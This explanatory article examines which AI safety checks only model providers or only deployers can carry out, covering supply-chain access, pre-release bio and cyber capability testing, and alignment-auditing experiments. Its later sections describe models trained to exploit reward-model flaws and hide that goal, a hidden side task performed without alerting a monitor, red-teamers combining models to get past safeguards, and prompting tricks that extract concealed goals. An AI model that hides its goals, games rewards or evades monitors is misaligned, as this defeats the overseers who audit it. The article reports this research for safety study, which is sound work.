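# Which AI safety properties only a model provider can verify, and which only a deployer can

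## Who is who, and what each party can see

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a company sets by training the program on large amounts of data. Many organisations rent a model over a network or download one instead of training their own, then add instructions, filters and databases and connect the result to their own business. A fault can arise at any stage from training to use, and the firm where it began may lack the information that would reveal it. Whether only the model's maker or only the organisation using it can carry out a given safety check depends on what each has access to.

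A safety property is a claim about how a model or system will or will not behave, stated precisely enough to test. One example is "This chatbot never offers a refund that the shop's policy forbids." Verifying such a claim means gathering evidence that would probably have exposed it as false if it were. A demonstration on ten polite questions does not verify the claim, because a faulty chatbot would probably pass it too.

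### The chain

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a chatbot to answer its customers and issue small refunds. Neumann and Singh (2026) use a similar chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* to show that one product can involve many organisations. In its fullest form, the chain of organisations behind the shop's chatbot has six roles.

| Role | What it does | In the shop's case |
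|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a model and releases it or sells access to it | The AI company whose model writes the replies |
| Host | Runs models, its own or others', and serves them over a network | A cloud company |
| Downstream modifier | Changes the weights of someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) | A contractor that trains the model on old support conversations |
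| System provider | Builds a product on a model and sells it under its own name | A customer-service software firm |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own users | The shop |
| User | Puts requests to the system | A shopper with a broken chair |

One company often fills several of these roles. Alibaba is both model provider and host because it releases the weights of its models and also charges customers to run those models on its cloud (*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Anthropic sells other firms access to its Claude models and also makes its own programming product, Claude Code. Downstream modifiers are the hardest group to keep track of. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, has counted more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst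 and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modifier can fine-tune a model without knowing how its maker built it, and that the maker may not know that the fine-tuning happened or what it was for.

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" both for a company that makes a general-purpose model and for one that makes a system. Under the Act, the AI company and the software firm in the shop's chain are therefore both providers, and the shop is the "deployer". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find this usage unhelpful and use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use. A sentence about what deployers can see may therefore refer to the software firm in one text and the shop in another.

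### What each side holds

The model provider has the weights, the training data, saved versions of the model from earlier in training, and the settings of each run. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes how investigators can use these materials after an incident. They can trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, compare the weights before and after a change, or search for a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that someone planted in training. The provider also has versions of the model that customers never receive, such as the helpful-only model, which the provider has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use it to find out what the model can do, rather than what it will agree to do.

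A provider that serves its own models also has traffic, from far more customers than any one deployer could observe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. A tool call is a model's request for connected software to do something, such as send an email.

The same study acknowledges that such traffic reveals little. Anthropic could not reliably join one customer's requests into a single working session, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever went through. It estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human involved in some way. That estimate relied on Claude's reading of each call, and manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Any human review that happened later would not have appeared in the traffic. The furniture shop, by contrast, knows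 whether an employee approves its refunds. Anthropic could follow work from start to finish only in Claude Code, where it is also the system provider.

The deployer's side has the instructions given to the model, the documents the chatbot consults, its tools and permissions, and the logs of what it did. The software firm may keep some of this and show the shop only a summary. Only the shop knows what happens outside the software, including who its customers are, what they complained about, and whether the money arrived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun believe organisations in this position are usually the first to detect an incident, but give no figures.

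Traffic that passes through a host may not reach the model provider. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is a service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs models made by other companies. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some model providers require human review of prompts and outputs as a condition of access to their models. For those models, AWS stores the material for up to 30 days and does any reviewing itself, and the model provider does not receive it. Amazon can therefore know more about how a model is used on Bedrock than the company that trained it.

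Some evidence is usually unavailable to anyone after a reply, because operators rarely save it. This includes the full text given to the model and the numbers computed inside the model as it produced the reply. If the provider then updates the model without notice, anyone who repeats the shopper's question next week will be testing a different model.

### Kinds of access

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to inspect and change the weights and to read the model's activations, the internal numbers just mentioned. Grey-box access lies between the two, but writers define it differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it to mean a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next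 word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, instructions and tool records, with no view of the internals. The shop might have full grey-box access in the second sense but none in the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers things such as training data, documentation, logs and helpful-only models.

How much an outsider learns depends on the model version and the time allowed, as well as the type of access. Charnock and colleagues observe that the safeguards on a released product can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, so black-box access to a helpful-only version can reveal more than unlimited use of the public one. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

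Access is also always access to some particular thing. A model provider with white-box access to its model may have no access of any kind to the shop's refund software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case that brings this out. A financial advice firm runs an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. There are five candidate causes:

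- poisoned fine-tuning data
- a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults
- a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an outsider has slipped into its input
- an update to the model
- weak checks on the transaction tool

The firm can check its documents, logs and permissions and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model provider can test whether the fine-tuning data is the cause. A regulator who arrives afterwards has only the outputs and must infer the cause by probing the system or building a stand-in for it. Because the evidence is split, neither the firm nor the provider can rule out all five causes alone.

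### Three meanings of "only"

The claim that only one party can verify something may mean sole possession, where nobody else has what the check requires. Before release, only the company that trained a model has it. After release, the record of whether a shopper received her refund is in the shop's accounts, and none of that information has to pass through the model.

Often, though, access is barred: another party could have the information, but a contract or a trade secret keeps it from them. On Bedrock, for example, the rules changed within months while the technology stayed much the same. Before June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported, model providers never saw what Bedrock customers typed. Claude Fable 5 then arrived on the condition that prompts and outputs go to Anthropic for 30 days. AWS now calls that setting a legacy one and no longer shares the content.

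Courts can lift a bar of this kind, but they rarely do. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A court did order disclosure of the source code for a similar program, FST. Auditors then found a design choice, not apparent from the documentation, that later proved to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Before that order, even the most skilled defence experts could not have found the flaw.

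In the remaining cases, others have what they need to check a property but lack the skill, scale or motive to do it. A shop that downloads an open-weight model has the same weights as the company that trained it, but probably employs nobody who could interpret the model's activations. Cen and colleagues count expertise, computing power and infrastructure among seven sources of inequality between parties in AI disputes, and consider these three under-discussed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) likewise describes technical know-how and evaluation resources as concentrated among the makers of general-purpose models. Deployers also skip checks they could do. For example, the shop could compare its chat logs with its refund records every month, but may never do so.

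The remedy depends on which meaning applies. A party that is barred from running a check needs a new contract or a court order, while one that could run it but doesn't needs money, staff or an incentive. The line between sole possession and barred access is not sharp, because weights are files that can be copied, and much of what looks like sole possession is a decision not to share.

Cen and colleagues argue that one type of access can often substitute for another, so good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests can partly make up for limited access to the model. FST shows the limit of this, since reading the documentation would not have exposed the flaw. A more promising substitute is to run the check where the data is stored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service in which customers can keep the records of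 their use in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search those records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the service's public beta in November.

### Knowing, controlling and being liable

Being able to verify a property doesn't mean being able to act on it. A company that publishes a model's weights may later discover a dangerous flaw in them, but it can't withdraw the systems that others have already built. The shop, by contrast, can switch its chatbot off in a minute without knowing why it misbehaved.

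Legal liability can fall on yet another party. Reed and colleagues note that regulation usually places responsibility on the organisation carrying out the regulated activity, on the assumption that it can foresee and control the risks. A bank that uses a rented model may therefore be held responsible for a weakness that a supplier introduced. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but have regulators also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

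*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It assigns each risk task to whoever has "access to information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability" sufficient to act on it, or substantially more of these than others in the chain. Model developers are responsible for tests that need the model or its training data, including tests for dangerous capabilities. Downstream firms are responsible for establishing the context of use, asking for further information where they need it, and reporting serious faults back up the chain. Anyone who substantially fine-tunes a model should consider taking on the developer's tasks for the part they changed.

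The words about opportunity matter most because, without them, a firm could escape a duty by never building the logs that would give it the information. The rule also depends on information moving in both directions. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA had already called for information about intended uses to pass down the chain and information about modifications and actual effects to pass back up.

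### Effects that arise between components

A rule that gives each duty to whoever has the information works badly when nobody has it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that has to manage it. A supplier may keep its knowledge confidential, or may not realise it has created a risk. The risk may also come from interactions between several suppliers' technologies, and so appear only once the system is in use.

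Neumann and Singh call such interactions a cascade. They argue that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, so no party may be able to see or control an effect that several components produce together. In their example, an employee tells his company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads the combined text and classifies it as a crisis. The company's server then passes on a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. The employee's passing complaint becomes a high-priority case with a formal report on file, although each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

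The example is invented, and the paper does not measure how often such cases occur. It argues that audits of a model usually examine it apart from any deployment, and so would never include that database or that crisis service. Audits of the finished application might detect the unwanted report without identifying the component that caused it. Open weights would help only with the last step, because the database and the classifier would remain as opaque as before. The problem is harder with systems that choose their own tools while running, because their components can change from one request to the next.

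"Escape everyone" is a little too strong if it means that nobody could notice. The employer in the example could notice by checking a sample of its crisis reports against what employees had written. To find the cause, it would need records of what the database added, how the outside service reached its verdict, and what text the model finally received. In a chain like this one, three different companies may hold those records.

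## Dangerous capabilities: tests run before a model is released

Until a company releases a model, there are no deployers, no records of customers' use and no users to report faults. The company that trained the model is in the best position to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. The leading providers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release.

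Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes this testing at length. Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, which it launched on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

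### Threat models and thresholds

Testing begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use an existing type of weapon that might do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new weapon but lacks one of the few specialists in the world who could guide the work. A model reaches this threshold if it could take that specialist's place from design to deployment.

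Cyber risk has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model could run a whole operation alone and develop new methods of attack as it went. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

Providers set these thresholds themselves. While preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out two ways a model can reach its Critical level for cyber capability. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On September 3, two days after the Mythos card, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical. The labels alone don't show that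 Astra was the more dangerous model, because the two companies used different definitions and tests.

### Testing a model that would normally refuse

Refusals would hide much of what a model can do, so Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on a helpful-only version. Removing refusals this way is one part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers also give the model tools, web search, time to reason and more than one attempt.

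The helpful-only version was an imperfect stand-in for the finished model. It came from an earlier point in training and still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that this version's scientific judgment was somewhat worse than the finished model's, and said this modestly reduced confidence in the assessment. The version that refuses least may therefore be less capable than the released model.

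Three automated tests addressed CB-1. The first had two long virology tasks covering the steps needed to acquire a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the second, a set of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In the third, the model had to design DNA that would pass the safety screening run by companies that make DNA to order and still produce a working virus. It met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic intends to drop this test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory.

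For CB-2, Anthropic used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. In one task, Mythos 5.1 used RNA sequences with measured scores to predict the scores of others and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of them on design and 90% on prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat them all. In the other task, it had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Using only its general knowledge, it did better than a standard application of a specialised protein model.

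Anthropic considered those scores necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model was close to replacing a specialist, and gave considerable weight to what happened when people worked with the model.

### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without, perhaps with only a search engine. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included trials on acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

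More recent trials also compare one model with another. *Section 2*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes a virology trial in which participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The better result for the older Opus model suggests that differences of about a point may be noise. No participant produced a complete protocol.

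The published results for Mythos 5.1 include no control group working without the model. Anthropic relied on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they received. The uplift scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Biologists gave a median score of 2. Two chemists gave a 3, meaning help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave a 0. With so few raters and such a wide spread, the results depend a good deal on which experts are chosen.

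In a separate 16-hour exercise, five teams worked on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with someone skilled in using language models. The two teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than the others, but the strongest team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

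*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar findings from the next card. On one problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without Mythos 5.2, and on another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model's submissions. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

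Such answers are a weak substitute for a comparison group, since participants have to imagine how they would have managed alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar doubt in its contribution to the Mythos 5.1 card. It suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated the productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they put at about four times.

### The cyber tests

Computers can grade most cyber tests directly, because an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) either succeeds or fails. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. In one, the model received crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into exploits. In another, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, it had to find flaws in fully patched open-source programs and then exploit them.

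| Result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| OSS-Fuzz attempts that earned the top score | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| OSS-Fuzz attempts that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The three models found flaws about equally often, but the two Mythos models were much better than Opus 5 at turning them into attacks. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs. Ten weeks later, its successor scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

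The tests may overstate the danger in some ways. The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, one of the defences a real attacker would have to defeat. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real flaws, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

### From results to safeguards

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed CB-1, without claiming to know that it had. It applied the matching protections, including classifiers (separate programs that check requests and replies as they happen), limits on who can obtain exemptions, and security against theft of the weights.

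Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the upper threshold. The red teams had found that the model rarely offered new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited. Anthropic nevertheless kept the wider biology restrictions it had introduced with Mythos 5. It had already warned, in a post about the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, that the model could give a malicious actor help unavailable elsewhere.

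Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but objects that such decisions come down to "vibes". He wants Anthropic to explain what higher result would have changed its mind, and he doubts that the method would catch a decisive jump in ability beforehand. His objection is fair, because without a stated pass mark it is hard to judge whether the check would have caught a model that did have the ability. The automated tests can't settle whether a model reaches CB-2, since Mythos 5.1 already exceeds most of their thresholds, so the decision depends on a small number of experts being able to recognise when a model is a world-class collaborator.

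### Why a customer cannot repeat the tests

A hospital group that tried to check Anthropic's cyber results before adopting Fable 5.1 would mostly be measuring an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers flagged the work in every cyber capability test that Anthropic tried, and on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers when that happens. The hospital would also have trouble measuring Astra's underlying cyber ability, which OpenAI rates as Critical, because Astra refuses to write demonstration exploits, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

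A score from a released model is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do, and is little help in predicting what would happen if someone got past the filters. The score may be enough for an ordinary deployer, because its staff will use the filtered product, but it isn't enough for deciding how strong the filters need to be.

Another obstacle is that outsiders can read the scores but often can't inspect the questions. A realistic exam on making a pathogen, published with its marking scheme, would help anyone trying to make a pathogen. Publishing it could also spoil the exam, since later models might learn the answers in training.

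Customers also get access to a model too late for their tests to affect the safeguards it launches with. Anthropic tests several versions during training and chooses the safeguards before launch. The provider of a hosted model can tighten its filters after launch, but some harm may already have happened.

These obstacles affect some customers more than others. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public, and security teams can now apply for advanced cyber access to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so a vetted security firm could repeat a good part of the cyber chapter. For everyone else, the obstacle is mostly barred access, in the sense used earlier, because Anthropic could share the unfiltered model but chooses not to. Only the timing of the tests, which run before release, gives the provider something close to sole possession.

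### The provider's score is a lower bound too

A model's scores also depend on how testers run it, so removing the filters doesn't reveal its true maximum. On ExploitBench, Anthropic tried having the software tell the model to keep going whenever it stopped early, an instruction that any user could write. The average number of steps completed towards a full exploit rose modestly, from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16.

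Test results also depend on reasoning settings, and more reasoning doesn't always produce a higher score. In a test of completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. A tester who ran it only with extended reasoning on would have underestimated the risk.

Small changes to a test can reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated the virology questions to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but they show that a gap of a few points is too small to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

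Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that an early version of Mythos Preview was much weaker at cyber tasks than the one released to customers in April. People disagreed about that model's abilities partly because they were looking at different versions. Expert red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 also used an early version, which Anthropic describes as representative.

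Budgets also limit these tests, because a determined group could spend much more than the tests allow. In the RNA task, people had up to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small chunks of text in which models read and write. At the standard price of Mythos 5.2, a million tokens costs at most $40, far less than a specialist's pay for an afternoon. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic allowed it 24 hours and two million tokens and showed it eight earlier attempts.

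After release, customers add to the model the provider tested by connecting it to laboratory software, giving it better scaffolding (the surrounding program that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts), or combining it with other models. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never obtained a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by adding a weaker model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own, so the combination may have added little. However, a test of one model in isolation would have missed the combination.

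Providers can respond by leaving a margin between the measured score and the point at which they add safeguards. Anthropic does this for CB-1, and OpenAI did it in its first announcement about Astra, when it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A lower bound on a model's capability can support that statement, but it cannot show that the model lacks the capability.

### When the weights are public

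Filters that run on a provider's servers offer no protection once anyone can download the weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained one version on threat-related biology tasks with web access and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

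The researchers then compared these versions with closed and open-weight models. The altered gpt-oss did worse than the main closed model in the comparison, OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss may have marginally raised biological capability, but it did not substantially advance it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered version did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

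The comparison with o3 is more informative because OpenAI had already assessed how dangerous o3 was. The comparison with other open models measures only how much risk the release adds. A series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, could all pass that test while the total risk kept rising.

The study is more convincing than a test of the unaltered model because OpenAI modified the model as a capable attacker might. OpenAI also used its own training systems, which few attackers could match. But the result is still a lower bound on what attackers could get the model to do, since they have no launch deadline and can return to the same weights years later with better training methods and tools.

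Before release, only OpenAI could run the check. Now that the weights are public, any university, government or criminal group with enough skill and computing power can run it without bypassing a filter or signing a contract. Outsiders can therefore correct the provider's estimate, but only after the release. A separate problem is that customers may accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for ordinary work.

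### Outside testers and governments

Providers let some outsiders test a closed model before release. METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, another capability for which Anthropic has a threshold. METR had access for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. It ran three tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with Anthropic's own thresholds.

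An outsider can judge independently, but the provider selects the evidence. Short access also limits how much of a model's capability an evaluator can elicit. An evaluator that finds nothing in ten days has established a weaker lower bound on that capability than a provider that has worked with the model for months.

Outside groups had a narrower role in the biology tests. The research company SecureBio helped to build some of them, Dyno graded the RNA work, and Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise. None of the three gave a published verdict on whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, so the public has only Anthropic's interpretation of mostly private material.

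Government institutes could fill this gap and have done some of the work. The contents of an earlier Anthropic card list biological red teaming with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and separate testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute also tested version 5.2, but the results appear under alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do more than what it can do.

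A government tester may have knowledge that a company lacks, such as classified information about weapons programmes, and it doesn't profit from the launch. It still needs the unfiltered model, more time than the few days the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and permission to publish an unfavourable result. A law or contract could guarantee longer access to a helpful-only version before launch. The government could then run the tests too, though the provider would still have to hand over the model.

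## Hidden goals: an experiment that gave auditors different access

Capability tests aren't designed to reveal whether training has given a model a goal its maker never intended, and a model could also learn to conceal such a goal. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. One team had roughly the access of a paying customer, and the other three had close to the access of a model provider.

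### How the model acquired its goal

Companies often train language models using a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Anthropic's researchers gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting such flaws.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that started from a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. The imaginary paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to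 telling users to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing this.

Marks and colleagues then tested preferences they had left out of the second stage, and the model acted on those too. A single goal of doing whatever the model had learned that reward models score highly would explain this, but training in 47 separate habits would not. The concealment also served that goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that, under one of the imaginary preferences, reward models gave extremely low scores to any reply admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

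### Four teams and three routes

The teams knew neither the goal nor how Anthropic had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and the fourth had only black-box access. They had three days to identify the goal behind the model's odd habits, and listing the habits was not enough. Only the three teams with fuller access succeeded.

Searching the training data was the most direct route, since the Oxford documents nearly stated the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran automated auditors on the same model, those that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately.

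Auditors could also look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to one idea, so this separate program learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. In the open replication, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one feature was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or urged users to vote. The same feature was active on the documents about the Oxford study, linking these habits to a common source.

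Behavioural probing doesn't require access to the model's internals. The model had learned secrecy in its role as an assistant, so auditors tried taking it out of that role by having it write the user's next message or complete a passage that described the assistant in the third person. The first method revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replication, where revelations fell to almost zero after training in concealment.

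The sparse autoencoder's success depended heavily on its training data. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could win when its autoencoder had been trained on the same documents as the model, but failed when those documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the autoencoder may have served as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

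### What a customer could repeat

| Technique | What it requires | Customer of a hosted model | Firm that downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Starting the model's reply for it, or having it write the user's turn | Control over the exact text the model receives | Only where the provider allows it | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | No | Yes, with enough skill |
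| Training-data search | The training data | No | Rarely, because most companies that publish weights keep the data |

The furniture shop could therefore try no more than the losing team did, and perhaps less. Downloading an open-weight model would give the shop the activations but usually not the documents that explain them. Nothing technical prevents a provider from letting an outside auditor search the data on the provider's own servers, so this is another case of barred access.

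The experiment doesn't establish how much each kind of access contributed. The winning teams had both weights and data, and only one team had neither, so that team may have failed because its members were less lucky or less skilled. Human auditors also can't repeat the same audit, because they already know the hidden goal.

### Automated auditors, with and without the data

Bricken and colleagues built an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. They could restart it as often as they liked, and it found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stay with it, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Even that figure may overstate the agent's ability, because they had used the same game to develop it.

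In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether auditing agents could find a model's hidden goal without seeing its training data. They used a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two altered copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. With the autoencoder and no training data, the agents found the goal 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

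So the training data isn't essential, though the method still requires the weights. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents limited to data from the first stage, apparently because they expected the fault to be in the later stages and looked there.

The texts these tools produce can be wrong. Some describe phrases that never appear in the conversation, which a reader can check, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a small Qwen model in which researchers first trained the tool on implausible statements. The tool then rebuilt activations almost as accurately as before, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the part that writes the text is a full language model, so it may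 infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Auditors can use these texts to form suspicions, but they need to confirm them some other way.

Anthropic did this with a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Any customer would have noticed a reply in Russian, but only Anthropic could search the training data for the cause.

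### When black-box auditors do well

Inspecting a model's internals is not always the best way to find its hidden goals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run.

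With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, having the target continue each one as plain text, and returning all the results. No tool that read or altered activations did as well overall. For some models that had learned to criticise AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two black-box tools reached 15.

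Black-box methods also worked best in Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The researchers trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In two of three settings, starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" let an auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time. However, the auditor already knew what kind of secret to look for, and in the gender setting it had only two answers to choose from.

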